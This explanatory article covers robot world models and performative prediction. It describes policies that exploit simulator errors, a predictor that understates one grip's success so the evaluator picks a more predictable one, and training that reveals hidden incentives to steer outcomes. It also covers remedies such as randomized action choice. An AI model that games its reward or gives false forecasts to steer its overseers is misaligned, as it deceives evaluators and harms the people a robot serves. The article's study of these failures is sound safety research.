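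Evaluators can sometimes steer an agent away from an accident without seeing an accurate video of it. In the cliff-edge experiment by Rahtz and colleagues, low scores near the edge were enough to keep the agent away. This works when people can recognise the danger in advance. They may not notice a cracked handle on a full pan, and the world model's training data probably has no examples of one breaking.

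### How a policy comes to exploit the errors

Choosing the action with the best predicted outcome favours predictions that are too optimistic. Suppose a robot considers eight actions that would all fail, and a simulator wrongly shows 8% of failures as successes, which is about DreamTrue's rate. If the errors are independent, there is about a 50% chance that at least one action looks successful. At Ctrl-World's rate of 18%, the chance is about 80%. The robot, or an evaluator choosing for it, would then pick an action that fails because the video wrongly showed it succeeding.

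Training strengthens this effect by making the favoured actions more common. Suppose a robot can pick up a glass with a careful grasp or a quick, shallow one. The careful grasp works 80% of the time, both in reality and in the world model. The shallow grasp works 30% of the time in reality but 90% of the time in the world model, which shows most of the misses as successes.

| | Shallow grasps | Simulated success | Real success |
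|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 5% | 80.5% | 77.5% |
| After training | 100% | 90% | 30% |

Before training, the simulated success rate is only 3 points too high, and a developer could reasonably call the world model accurate. But the shallow grasp earns more simulated reward, so the policy uses it more and more. By the end of training, the policy scores higher in the simulator, but the robot performs much worse. The world model is unchanged, but the policy has shifted to the actions that the model predicts worst. An accuracy test on the old policy's actions would not detect this problem.

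A human evaluator can stop the process only if the error is visible. ReQueST shows people the rollouts with the highest predicted reward. Their feedback can correct the reward model, but not a video that convincingly shows the wrong result. Li and colleagues acknowledge that a similar problem could affect DreamTrue. Its automatic judge works from images, so when something blocks the view, it may reward contact that looks plausible but is physically wrong.

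These errors can all occur without an incentive to mislead. Ctrl-World is not rewarded when an evaluator believes that a missed grasp succeeded, and a frozen world model gives the same forecast whatever the evaluator chooses. Any errors caused by rewarding a predictor for its accuracy would be additional.

Developers can try to keep the policy away from situations for which the world model had little training data. Tseng and colleagues describe two earlier methods that do this by estimating the model's uncertainty. MOReL ends a simulated run when the uncertainty passes a limit, while MOPO subtracts a larger penalty from the reward as uncertainty grows. A common way to estimate uncertainty is to train several models and measure how much their predictions differ. This helps when the models make different mistakes, but if they were all trained on recordings in which nearly every grasp succeeds,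 they may all wrongly predict that the glass will rise.

Real attempts are a more reliable check, because a policy that exploits an error in the world model will soon fail and produce a recording of the failure. A few dozen tries on plastic cups would show that the shallow grasp succeeds only 30% of the time. But when a robot gets a single attempt with a patient or a family heirloom, a failure would provide the data to correct the model only by causing the harm that the simulation was supposed to prevent.

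## When does a forecast change the outcome it predicts?

A forecast can change the outcome it predicts when people act on it, which can make the forecast wrong or right. If a navigation service predicts light traffic on a road, for example, drivers switch to that road and fill it. A forecast that influences the outcome it predicts is called a *performative prediction*. A world model can also get an outcome wrong because it misjudges how a robot or an object will move.

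*Performative Prediction* (Hardt and Mendler-Dünner, 2023) traces the problem to economist Oskar Morgenstern, who argued in 1928 that published economic forecasts invalidate themselves because people react to them. Machine learning theory mostly assumed that predictions had no effect on outcomes until Juan Perdomo and colleagues published a mathematical framework for such effects in 2020.

### Models that change their own data

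In this framework, the data depend on which model people are using. Let θ stand for the model's parameters, D(θ) for the distribution of cases that arises once people use the model, and ℓ(θ; z) for the penalty the model receives on case z. The *performative risk* is the model's average penalty on the data that it brings about:

$$PR(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{z \sim D(\theta)}\big[\ell(\theta; z)\big]$$

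A model is *performatively stable* if no other model would have a lower penalty on the data that deploying the first model produces. It is *performatively optimal* if no other model has a lower performative risk, which is a model's penalty on the data that its own deployment produces.

Suppose a robot delivers supplies in a hospital, and a screen shows a forecast of the chance that it will be late. When the forecast is high, more nurses fetch supplies themselves and crowd the lifts, which delays the robot. The true chance of the robot being late is 22.5% plus a quarter of the forecast. The penalty is the squared difference between the forecast and the result, which is 1 if the robot is late and 0 if it is on time.

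| Forecast shown | True chance of delay | Performative risk |
|---|---|---|
| 30% | 30% | 0.210 |
| 20% | 27.5% | 0.205 |

The 30% forecast is stable because it matches the rate of delays that follows. The 20% forecast understates the risk by 7.5 points, but it is optimal because it keeps some nurses out of the lifts, which makes delays rarer and therefore easier to predict.

Hardt and Mendler-Dünner separate these effects into *learning*, which means predicting current conditions well, and *steering*, which means changing the conditions. If the nurses kept behaving as they did when the screen showed 30%, showing 20% instead would raise the penalty from 0.210 to 0.220. But their behaviour changes, which lowers the penalty by 0.015 to 0.205, below the original 0.210.

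Developers who keep retraining on recent data will usually move towards the stable forecast if the model's influence is weak enough. If the screen first shows 0%, the robot is late 22.5% of the time. Showing 22.5% raises delays to 28.1%, showing 28.1% raises them to 29.5%, and the forecast settles at 30%. Hardt and Mendler-Dünner compare stable points to echo chambers, because developers see no reason in the data to change the model even when another would do better.

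### When a public forecast can be right

Let f(p) be the true probability of an event after someone announces a forecast of p. A *fixed point* is a forecast for which f(p) = p, so it remains correct after people have reacted to it. In 1954, Emile Grunberg and Franco Modigliani, and separately Herbert Simon, showed that a fixed point exists whenever f is continuous. On a square graph of f(p) against p, a continuous f is an unbroken line from the left edge to the right, so it must meet the diagonal, where f(p) = p.

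People often act only when a forecast passes a threshold, which makes f jump. Suppose a robot is carrying a fragile load, and a helper steadies it only if the forecast chance of breakage is above 70%. The load has a 10% chance of breaking with help and a 90% chance without. The true chance is therefore 90% if the forecast is 70% or lower and 10% if it is higher, so no forecast is a fixed point.

Retraining doesn't solve this. A model trained on unaided loads will forecast 90%, so the helper will come. Retrained on those results, it will forecast 10%, the helper will stay away, and the next retraining will return the forecast to 90%. If the helper instead came with a probability equal to the forecast, f would be continuous and a forecast of 50% would be correct.

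### Why a predictable outcome scores better

A *scoring rule* grades a probability forecast after the outcome is known. It is *proper* if an honest forecast gets the highest expected score when the forecast cannot affect the outcome, and *strictly proper* if every other forecast then gets a lower expected score. The logarithmic score, for example, is the natural logarithm of the probability the forecast gave to the actual outcome. If an event has a 90% chance, a forecast of 90% scores −0.33 on average, 70% scores −0.44, and 99% scores −0.47.

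Honest forecasts score better when the outcome is easier to predict. The expected logarithmic score is −0.69 for a 50% event, −0.33 for a 90% event and −0.06 for a 99% event. A weather forecaster cannot exploit this, because announcing rain does not cause it. But if forecasts influence events, a predictor can score better by making the outcome more certain.

*Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* (Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a newspaper that publishes the chance of a bank run. Readers withdraw more money when the forecast is higher, so publishing the forecast changes the chance of a run. The forecast matches the resulting chance only at 10%, 60% and 90%. The logarithmic score is the same for the honest 10% and 90% forecasts, although the bank will probably fail if the newspaper publishes the second. Under the paper's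 formula for how readers react, the best-scoring forecast is about 97%, even though publishing it produces a run only about 94% of the time.

To see why the best-scoring forecast is usually not a fixed point, let S(p, q) be the expected score for announcing p when the true probability is q, and let G(p) = S(p, p) be the score of an honest forecast. For an event that either happens or doesn't, Oesterheld and colleagues show that the effect of slightly raising the forecast is

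$$\frac{d}{dp}\,S(p, f(p)) = G''(p)\,\big(f(p) - p\big) + f'(p)\,G'(p)$$

The first term moves the forecast towards the truth and is zero at a fixed point. The second term rewards changes that make the outcome more predictable. It is zero only if a small change in the forecast has no effect on the outcome, or if the forecast is at the probability where the score for an honest forecast is lowest, which is 50% for the usual scoring rules.

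In the hospital example, the score is the negative of the squared penalty. At the 30% fixed point, the first term is 0 and the second is −0.1, so lowering the forecast improves the score. At 20%, the terms are +0.15 and −0.15, so they cancel.

#### How far the forecast can be from the truth

Oesterheld and colleagues prove that every strictly proper scoring rule has this problem in some situations, even when the forecast's influence is weak and there is only one fixed point. If f is drawn at random from a broad class of smooth functions, the best-scoring forecast is almost never a fixed point, leaving aside forecasts of complete certainty.

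They also limit the size of the error. Let L be the most that the true probability can change for each point of change in the forecast. Under the squared penalty, the best-scoring forecast for a yes-or-no event satisfies

$$|p - f(p)| \le L\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big| \qquad\text{and, if } L < 1,\qquad |p - p^*| \le \frac{L}{1-L}\,\big|p - \tfrac{1}{2}\big|$$

where p* is the fixed point. In the hospital, L is 0.25 and p is 20%, so the forecast can be at most 7.5 points from the truth and 10 points from the fixed point. It reaches both limits. When L is 1 or more, there is no useful general limit on the distance from a fixed point.

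The team also simulated events with five possible outcomes and randomly generated responses to the forecast. In the 948 cases that finished, the average error was 0.100, measured as the straight-line distance between the announced and true probabilities. The error would be about this large if one probability were 7 points too high and another 7 points too low. The average distance from the fixed point was 0.152. The responses were artificial, so the results do not measure how much forecasts would influence events in a real kitchen or warehouse.

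For yes-or-no events, a specially designed scoring rule can bring the best-scoring forecast as close to the truth as developers want, but it makes some errors matter far more than others. If L is 0.5 and the error must stay within 0.01, the rule makes accuracy near 67% count roughly 360 times as much as accuracy near 50%, so a predictor trained on it could be very inaccurate near 50%. With three or more outcomes, no proper scoring rule can reduce the error to nearly zero for every response of a given strength. A robot carrying a load can easily have three outcomes, since the load might arrive intact, break, or hit someone.

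### Scoring the helper's forecast

The helper example has only two outcomes, but the best-scoring forecast still leads to a broken load. The table gives the expected logarithmic score for four possible announcements.

| Forecast announced | Helper comes | True chance of breakage | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | No | 90% | −2.08 |
| 70% | No | 90% | −0.44 |
| 71% | Yes | 10% | −1.15 |
| 90% | Yes | 10% | −2.08 |

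Announcing 70% gives the best score because it is the closest a forecast can get to the unaided 90% without bringing the helper. Announcing 71% would bring the helper and save 80 loads in every 100, but it would lower the score. Announcing 70% is also best under the squared penalty.

In this example, the best-scoring forecast brings help when the helper's threshold is below 50% and keeps the helper away when it is above 50%. If the helper came whenever the forecast was above 40%, a forecast just over 40% would score −0.55, while a forecast of exactly 40% would score −0.88. The best-scoring forecast would then bring help, although it would still be wrong.

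This can happen without the predictor aiming for broken loads, because training on live scores makes high-scoring forecasts more common, and 70% scores highest. A world model trained only on old recordings gets no reward for influencing new events. Oesterheld and colleagues describe other training methods that improve each forecast as if it didn't affect the outcome probabilities. If these methods converge, they reach a fixed point. When there are several fixed points, which one they reach depends on where training started, not on which scores best.

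Part of the difficulty is that the helper acts on a single number but needs to know how much help would reduce the chance of breakage. Separate *conditional predictions*, such as a 10% chance of breakage with help and 90% without, would supply this. However, *Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) shows that ordinary proper scoring rules can still fail to produce correct forecasts.

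### How forecasts shown for feedback affect events

A forecast changes the outcome most directly by influencing whether the evaluator approves or blocks an action. If the evaluator stops a pan from being moved because a generated video shows soup spilling, nobody finds out whether the soup would have spilled. *When Predictions Shape Reality* (Fybish and Susnjak, 2025) describes a similar loop in lending, where a bank's later training data may include only the loans it approved. False alarms are therefore harder to correct than missed dangers, because a forecast can be checked against the result only if the action goes ahead.

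Bystanders who see a forecast can change the outcome even if the evaluator does nothing. Suppose a warehouse robot projects its predicted path onto the floor. Workers who see that the robot will cross their path step aside, avoiding a collision. If the projection shows the robot stopping for them, they may start walking in front of it more often, leaving it less room to stop.

A forecast can also affect later events through training. When an evaluator gives a simulated rollout a low score, the policy learns to avoid that action, so it may later behave differently in another kitchen. This can happen even if no robot carries out the simulated action.

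Kim and Perdomo (2023), in *Making Decisions under Outcome Performativity*, study the simpler case in which a prediction changes the outcome but not the information used to predict it. Approving or blocking one action fits this case because the forecast cannot change the scene the camera has already recorded. Training on the evaluator's labels does not fit, because a changed policy will encounter different scenes.

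Even a frozen world model, which cannot learn to exploit its influence, can affect events in all of these ways.

### Warnings that prevent what they predict

People often make forecasts in order to change the outcome. Kim and Perdomo give the example of school systems that predict which students are unlikely to graduate. If a school responds by giving those students extra help, and the help leads them to graduate, the predictions will look wrong even though they served their purpose.

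A harmful forecast can look right because people act on it. Fybish and Susnjak describe models that predict whether a patient will die. A high predicted chance of death may lead doctors to withdraw life-saving treatment, and the patient's death then appears to confirm the forecast. Once treatment is withdrawn, doctors can't find out whether the patient could have lived with it.

In the helper example, announcing 90% is a useful warning if it means "this load will probably break unless someone steadies it". It brings the helper, who saves most loads. Announcing 70% keeps the helper away and gets a better logarithmic score than the warning does, but choosing it for those reasons is manipulation, because the forecast is selected for its effect on the outcome rather than for the information it gives.

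If a load stays intact after a warning, we can't tell whether the helper prevented a breakage. Similarly, if an operator takes over from a robot and the glass is undamaged, we can't tell whether the takeover was necessary.

A system that learns from the results of its own warnings can become worse at giving them. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024), in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems*, demonstrate this with a simulation:

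- At first, people receive no predictions, and about half of the cases end badly.
- A model trained on these cases then raises an alarm whenever the predicted risk is above 50%. People respond to every alarm, and none of the flagged cases ends badly.
- Developers retrain the model on the new results. It learns that cases like the flagged ones are safe and underestimates their risk. People receive too few alarms, and more cases end badly again.

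To avoid this, Boeken and colleagues propose a *baseline predictor*, which estimates what would happen if nobody saw the prediction. The correct baseline forecast for the unaided load is 90%, no matter how many loads the helper has saved.

Once people have started using the forecasts, a record of forecasts and outcomes is not enough to estimate this baseline. Developers can withhold forecasts in randomly chosen cases, but this may be unethical when a warning could prevent serious harm. They can sometimes measure the steps between forecast and outcome instead, such as whether the helper came. This works only if those measurements capture how the forecast affects the outcome and the data include comparable loads that received no help.

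### Accurate forecasts of bad outcomes

A forecaster can always make a certain kind of accurate prediction about events that respond to forecasts, even when no single forecast would stay correct after people respond to it. Perdomo (2025) proves this in *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* by randomizing the forecasts. Earlier methods needed the outcome to change smoothly with the forecast, but his result also covers people who respond only once the forecast crosses a threshold.

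His standard of accuracy builds on *calibration*, which means, for example, that events with a 70% forecast happen 70% of the time. He extends this to a chosen set of tests, such as whether forecasts are also right on average for heavy loads and for light ones. If x is the available information, p the forecast and y the outcome, the forecasts must satisfy

$$\Big|\,\mathbb{E}\big[c(x,p)\,(y-p)\big]\Big| \le \varepsilon$$

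for every test c, where ε is the permitted error. A test that always equals 1 checks only that the average forecast matches the average outcome. Other tests give more weight to particular loads or particular forecasts.

Perdomo's method makes a series of live forecasts and observes the outcomes. In one version, it chooses each new forecast so that the errors of similar past forecasts balance out. The final predictor then picks one of the earlier forecasting rules at random for each forecast it makes. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) extends this approach to more models and penalties. It shows that a random mixture of the models produced during training can be approximately stable, even when people act based on whether a forecast crosses a threshold.

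In the helper example, such a predictor could forecast exactly 70% three-quarters of the time and slightly more otherwise. When the forecast is exactly 70%, the helper stays away and 90% of the loads break. When it is slightly higher, the helper comes and 10% of the loads break. Overall, 0.75 × 90% + 0.25 × 10% = 70% of the loads break, which matches the average forecast.

These forecasts would pass any test that treats nearly identical forecasts nearly the same. But the helper treats 70% and 70.01% as completely different, and a test that also separated them would show errors of 20 and 60 percentage points. Always announcing 90% would be less accurate, but only 10% of the loads would break.

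Forecasts that are accurate in this sense can also have the worst possible performative risk. Perdomo gives an example in which the true probability is one percentage point above any forecast up to 50% and one point below any higher forecast. Mixing 50% with a number just above it produces calibrated forecasts, but their average squared penalty is about 0.25, the highest that any forecast gets in this example. Always announcing 0% or 100% gives a penalty of only 0.01, because people's reactions make the outcome almost certain. The penalty is the same whether the event almost certainly happens or almost certainly doesn't, so minimizing it doesn't favor the outcome that people want.

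The guarantee also requires many real outcomes. With ten tests and 95% confidence, Perdomo's formula limits the error to about 12 percentage points after 10,000 forecasts, though the actual error may well be smaller. A warehouse could collect that many results, but a family moving one antique cabinet could not.

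## Can a predictor steer people towards actions that are easier to predict?

A conditional prediction assumes a particular action by the helper, so it stays correct even if reading it changes what the helper does. For example, a predictor can make one forecast for the fragile load with a helper and another without one.

Hudson explains that a forecast affects an outcome through people's reactions to it, so a forecast that fixes the reaction in advance cannot affect the outcome this way. For this to work, the forecast must describe the action in enough detail. Hudson's example is a professor who gets a forecast for each nearby restaurant but not for each dish. A forecast of a disappointing lunch could lead the professor to order something cheap. Similarly, a forecast for "move the glass with grip A" doesn't specify the speed, so an operator who expects a breakage may slow the arm down.

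An evaluator who compares two grips needs a prediction of what would happen if the robot used each one. These predictions influence which grip the robot uses, and nobody can check the prediction for the grip it doesn't use. If developers reward the predictor for accuracy, it can score better by making a false prediction about one grip when this leads the evaluator to choose another whose result is easier to predict.

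### Two grips

*Decision Rules and Decision Markets*, a 2010 paper by Abraham Othman and Tuomas Sandholm that Hudson's work responds to, gives the standard example. In a robot version, grip A succeeds 50% of the time and grip B 25%. The evaluator follows the *max decision rule*, always choosing the action with the best forecast. The predictor then gets a logarithmic score for its forecast about the grip the robot used.

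With honest forecasts, the evaluator chooses A and the expected score is 0.5 ln 0.5 + 0.5 ln 0.5 = −0.693. If the predictor gives A only a 20% chance and B its true 25%, the evaluator chooses B and the expected score improves to 0.25 ln 0.25 + 0.75 ln 0.75 = −0.562. The table adds two other false forecasts.

| Forecast for A | Forecast for B | Grip used | Real success | Expected score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
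| 50% | 25% | A | 50% | −0.693 |
| 20% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.562 |
| 1% | 25% | B | 25% | −0.562 |
| 50% | 51% | B | 25% | −0.703 |

A predictor can lead the evaluator to choose B by understating A or by overstating B. Overstating B lowers the predictor's score, because the robot then uses B and tests the forecast. Understating A does not lower the score, however large the error, because the robot never uses A.

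An ordinary audit would also miss the false forecast. The predictor gave B a 25% chance, and B succeeds 25% of the time, so the predictor's record is perfectly calibrated. That record also looks better than an honest predictor's, although the robot now drops 75 of every 100 objects instead of 50.

When there are only two outcomes and the scoring rule treats them alike, a predictor can improve its score by steering the evaluator to the worse of two grips only if their success rates add up to less than 100%. It has no such incentive when the grips succeed 90% and 80% of the time, because the better grip is also more predictable. The incentive is therefore most common on hard tasks, where most attempts fail. It can also arise between a 90% grip and a 5% grip, since near-certain failure is easier to predict than fairly likely success. But an evaluator would probably be suspicious of a forecast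 that gave an obviously sound grip less than a 5% chance of success.

A predictor that forecasts where every object will end up has many more outcomes to get right. Suppose a robot could tidy some toys into any of six arrangements, all equally likely and equally welcome. An honest forecast would score −1.79 on average. If the robot leaves the toys on the floor, the result is certain and the score is 0. The predictor therefore scores better when the robot does nothing, even though people would prefer any of the six arrangements. Hudson cites earlier work by Evan Hubinger and colleagues that raises an extreme version of this worry, which is that a dead person is much easier to predict than a living one.

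### What the theorem rules out

Othman and Sandholm proved that switching to another scoring rule of the usual kind doesn't solve this problem. As Hudson states the result, no symmetric scoring rule is *quasi-strictly proper* when an evaluator combines it with the max decision rule. A quasi-strictly proper rule would guarantee that the forecasts with the highest expected score lead to the best action, that the forecast for this action is honest, and that the predictor gains nothing from false forecasts about the other actions.

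The theorem has three important conditions:

- There is a single predictor.
- The evaluator always picks the action with the best forecast and never chooses at random.
- The scoring rule is symmetric, so swapping the labels "success" and "failure" would not change any score.

The choice of symmetric rule doesn't matter in the grip example because, with two outcomes, every symmetric, strictly proper rule gives honest forecasts their lowest expected score at 50%, where grip A is. Moving the evaluator to B therefore improves the score under any of these rules. Under the squared penalty, for example, the average penalty falls from 0.25 to 0.1875.

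Developers could drop the symmetry by rewarding the predictor for good outcomes as well as accuracy. In their work on conditional forecasts, Boeken and colleagues prove that this can work with the score

$$S = U + \Delta\, S'$$

where U is the value of the outcome to the evaluator, S' is a proper score for accuracy, and both lie between 0 and 1. The weight Δ must be smaller than the gap in expected value between any two actions. The forecast must also affect the outcome only through the choice of action.

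If success with a grip is worth 1 and failure 0, the gap between A and B is 0.25, so Δ could be 0.2. Let S' be 1 minus the squared penalty. The predictor then has no incentive to understate A, because it scores 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.75 = 0.65 by forecasting honestly and only 0.25 + 0.2 × 0.8125 = 0.41 by steering the evaluator to B.

Someone has to put a number on every outcome, but developers usually ask for human feedback because they can't do that. When two actions have nearly equal value, Δ also has to be close to zero, which leaves very little reward for accuracy.

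### From a false forecast to a trained policy

When an evaluator uses forecasts to choose a single action, a false forecast may do no more harm than one dropped glass. In training, the same forecast also affects what the policy learns. The policy proposes both grips, and the evaluator compares the forecasts and prefers B. The reward model learns to score B above A, and reinforcement learning makes B more common, even though every part of the process except the predictor works as intended.

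Suppose evaluators prefer A to B in 90% of comparisons when the forecasts are honest. Under the Bradley-Terry model, A's score is then 2.2 points above B's. If the predictor understates A at 20%, the forecasts are nearly equal and evaluators might prefer B 60% of the time. B's score is then 0.4 points above A's, so training pushes the policy towards B instead of A. With eight candidate actions, a false forecast about one of them affects seven of the 28 possible comparisons.

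Hudson's central warning is that training a policy on forecasts of this kind would be disastrous, because the policy would learn to generate actions that are easy to predict instead of the ones people want.

Replacing the predictor with an unbiased one later might not repair the policy. After training, the policy seldom proposes grip A, so people have few chances to see that grip A is better. The reward model may also have learned something broader than a preference for one grip, such as giving a low score to any movement with an uncertain ending.

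Developers could easily mistake a shift towards more predictable actions for progress, because people generally like a robot that moves predictably and the predictor's measured accuracy would be improving. The warning sign would be a falling rate of real success, but in a varied workplace that could just as well mean the jobs had become harder.

### When training rewards steering

A predictor may not learn to make a false forecast, even if that forecast would score better. In *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift*, Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) call an incentive *present* if some behaviour would improve performance. It is *revealed* if the learning algorithm would pick up that behaviour given enough training, and *hidden* if not. A system *pursues* the incentive if it behaves that way.

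The incentive is hidden when developers fit the world model to old recordings and then freeze it. The model may still understate grip A, but only through prediction error.

Some developers keep correcting the predictor with the results of approved actions, as in *Rollback*. The predictor then has an incentive to steer people towards predictable actions, because its forecasts affect which actions the robot takes. Ordinary gradient descent usually doesn't teach it to act on that incentive. After the robot takes action B, the update moves the forecast for B towards what happened. The update treats the choice of B as given, so the predictor gets no credit for having caused it.

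Selecting predictors by their record can favour those that steer people towards predictable actions. Suppose one version of a predictor is honest and another understates A by accident. If each advises on 100 grasps, the second has a more than 99% chance of getting the better logarithmic score. A developer who keeps whichever version did best on live jobs would therefore almost certainly keep the one that understates A, even though nobody trained it to mislead.

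Hudson lists four ways in which a predictor could come to steer people even if developers never train it on the effects of its forecasts:

- **Search.** The predictor considers several possible forecasts and gives the one with the highest expected score. Developers may build this in, or the predictor may learn it.
- **Selection.** Something other than gradient descent favours accurate predictors, such as an algorithm that copies the best of a group, or competition between companies.
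- **Generalisation.** The predictor learns only from historical data, but behaves differently once it is in use and can tell that its forecasts have an influence.
- **New training methods.** Developers create powerful predictors by some process other than gradient-based updates.

Of these items, selection has experimental support, while generalisation is a conjecture about more capable systems. The last item is mainly a reminder that reassurance based on gradient descent may not last.

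### Experiments on hidden incentives

Krueger and colleagues tested selection with *population-based training*, which runs many learners side by side. At regular intervals, it replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20% and slightly changes settings such as the learning rate.

In one test, a learner had to predict two random numbers, each with an average of zero, so the best forecast for both was zero. But if the learner predicted more than 0.5 for one of them, the other varied less on the next step and was easier to predict. Such a prediction raised the expected squared error on the current step by at least 0.25 but reduced the error later. Learners that used only gradient descent almost never made such predictions, but learners under population-based training often did, especially when the population was large and its members were frequently replaced.

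In another test, the learner played a game against its own previous move. Cooperating took half a point off the current round's score and added a full point to the next round's. Krueger and colleagues set the learners to maximize only the current round's score, so no learner should have cooperated. Population-based training often produced learners that cooperated anyway.

Q-learning, a standard algorithm that estimates the value of each action, also kept cooperating about 80% to 90% of the time in three of five runs, even with no selection between learners and no weight on future rewards. The learner usually repeated its last move, so its estimate for cooperating included points that it had earned by cooperating on the previous move. A statistical accident like this can evidently lead a learner to act on an incentive that developers believe they have hidden.

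The team also simulated a news service that predicts what its users will click on. Users became more interested in whatever the service showed them, and those who disliked its choices used it less. With population-based training, predictions became accurate sooner, and users' interests changed faster and further. When learners of equal accuracy were compared, population-based training changed users' interests more than ordinary training did if the learners were more than 60% accurate, and less if they were below that. If the same holds for robots, tests on weak predictors could miss the problem.

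Krueger and colleagues built these effects into tiny artificial worlds, so the results show that a selection step can reveal a hidden incentive, but not how often real predictors would have one. Their proposed remedy, *context swapping*, rotates learners among copies of the environment so that each learner's influence benefits the next learner to arrive there. It brought the unwanted behaviour close to normal levels in most versions of the two small tests, but did not work for the news service. It probably wouldn't help with the grips either, because understating A improves the score on the next grasp, before any swap can take place.

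#### Does careful credit assignment remove the problem?

A forecast can't influence an outcome if people don't see it until the outcome is known. A developer could hide a random sample of forecasts and train only on those. Training would then not reward the predictor for influencing outcomes, and people could still use the remaining forecasts. On this view, steering results from careless training rather than a basic difficulty with prediction.

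This is a good argument for forecasts of a single event, such as whether a delivery robot will be late, but it is weaker for a choice between actions. Operators still have to choose a grip when the forecasts are hidden, and if they would always choose B on their own, the forecast for A still goes unchecked.

The precaution would have to cover every point at which someone chooses between predictors, not just the gradient updates. If a company trains five versions on hidden forecasts and then keeps the one with the best live record, it brings the incentive back. Hudson's generalisation route would also remain, because a capable enough predictor might work out that its forecasts affect decisions even if it was never rewarded for influencing them. That seems a remote concern for a model that only generates video of a robot arm. Hudson's experiments do not test this route, because they deliberately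 train predictors on how their forecasts affect the decision. For today's gradient-trained world models, careful credit assignment is probably enough to prevent deliberate steering, provided nobody selects them by live accuracy.

### Pessimism that nobody checks

A forecast for grip A can stay too low even if the predictor has no incentive to steer the robot. If its first forecast for A is mistakenly 20%, the robot uses B, and every new result is about B.

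Researchers call this the *selective labels* problem, because past decisions determine which cases have a known outcome. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) illustrates it with bail, an example from Lakkaraju and colleagues (2017). A court can find out whether a defendant would commit another crime before trial only if the judge releases them. The problem also makes a new system harder to evaluate because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for testing it come from the decisions it is meant to improve.

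Retraining can make the pessimism worse. Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, prove this with a very small example, which also works for a robot that carries glass and steel cups. Glass makes up 90% of the jobs, and every job would succeed. The predictor has a single adjustable number, θ, between 0 and an upper limit. Its forecast of success is

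$$P(\text{success}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-\theta x}}$$

where x is 1 for steel and −1 for glass. The evaluator approves any job with a forecast of at least 50%.

If θ starts at 0.1, the forecast is 52% for steel and 48% for glass, so the evaluator approves only steel. All the steel jobs succeed, and retraining on them raises θ to its limit. If that limit is 3, the forecast rises to 95% for steel and falls to 5% for glass, even though the retraining data include no glass jobs. If the predictor had been trained on all the jobs, θ would have fallen to 0, the forecast would have been 50% for both materials, and the evaluator would have approved every job.

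This predictor is unrealistically crude, since any gain in its confidence about steel lowers its confidence about glass. A larger model could raise one forecast without lowering the other. But large models share parameters between cases too, so results for steel cups can change their forecasts for glass in ways that nobody checks. The example also has no performative effect, because the forecasts never change how any job would turn out.

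A predictor can also keep underestimating a risk when special care prevents the bad outcomes that would otherwise appear in its records. Krueger and colleagues recount a medical example in which a model predicted a lower risk for pneumonia patients with asthma than for those without it, because doctors had treated the patients with asthma more aggressively.

Valdrighi and colleagues propose keeping the rejected cases in the training data and assuming the worst about them within a known range. An engineer might be sure that between 60% and 100% of glass jobs would succeed, for example. The possible error from one round of retraining grows with the share of rejected jobs and the width of the range. In a lending simulation, the method performed almost as well as retraining with every outcome known. It helps much less with an unfamiliar action, for which the engineer can't justify a range narrower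 than 0% to 100%.

The more direct solution is to try rejected actions occasionally. *Don't Throw it Away!* (2022) describes the general requirement that every case should have some chance of approval. A robot would therefore sometimes take actions that the predictor expects to fail, which is acceptable when it is working with steel cups but not with a patient.

### The experiment that is still missing

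Steering and selective labels look the same in a robot's records. In both cases, the forecasts for approved actions match their results, and the rejected actions have no results. Researchers could tell the two apart in a simulator that lets them try every action. A predictor that steers should underrate mainly the good actions whose outcomes are hard to predict. Errors from selective labels should also affect good actions with predictable outcomes.

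Hudson has proposed an experiment to test whether the effect carries over to a trained policy. Researchers would use population-based training to produce predictors that steer, ask people for feedback on the predictors' forecasts, and train a policy on that feedback. If the warning is right, the policy should become more predictable without getting better at doing what people want. A comparison group with frozen predictors would show how much of the change came from steering and how much from ordinary forecasting errors.

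As of October 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment testing whether a predictor steers people towards actions that are easier to predict, or reported the effect in a deployed robot. Existing studies cover separate parts of how it could happen. Krueger and colleagues showed that selection can reveal an incentive to influence outcomes. Hudson's toy experiments showed that a predictor trained on its influence becomes less accurate across all actions and less useful to the simulated person who relies on it. Neither study trained a policy on the resulting forecasts or involved human evaluators.

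## What can stop predictions from distorting the feedback?

A predictor can gain from understating how well grip A would work because nobody checks a forecast for a grip the robot doesn't use. Developers could remove that incentive by trying every grip occasionally, hiding some forecasts, rewarding the predictor for good results, or making two predictors compete. Each remedy changes how developers score the predictor, but none corrects a world model that has learned the wrong physics.

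### Trying every action occasionally

The same problem arises in *decision markets*, where experts bet on what would follow from each of several choices. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert who believes A's chance is really 70%, and agrees with the market about B, can profit only by correcting the forecast for A, and only if the manager hires A. The expert therefore has a reason to understate B's chance, even though B is the better choice.

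Their remedy is to choose at random, giving every action some chance, and to divide the score by the chance that the chosen action had:

$$S = \frac{s(p_a, o)}{d_a}$$

Here d_a is the probability that the evaluator chooses action a, and s is a proper score for the forecast p_a once the outcome o is known. If an action has a 1% chance of being chosen, its score is multiplied by 100 when the robot takes it. This weight offsets the low probability, so the predictor's expected score is the same as if the robot had tried every action once.

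Suppose the evaluator uses the grip with the better forecast 99% of the time and the other grip 1% of the time. An honest predictor's expected score is −0.693 for grip A and −0.562 for grip B, a total of −1.255. If the predictor instead gives A a falsely low forecast of 20%, its expected score for A falls to −0.916 and the total to −1.479. The robot now uses B 99% of the time, but this no longer improves the predictor's score.

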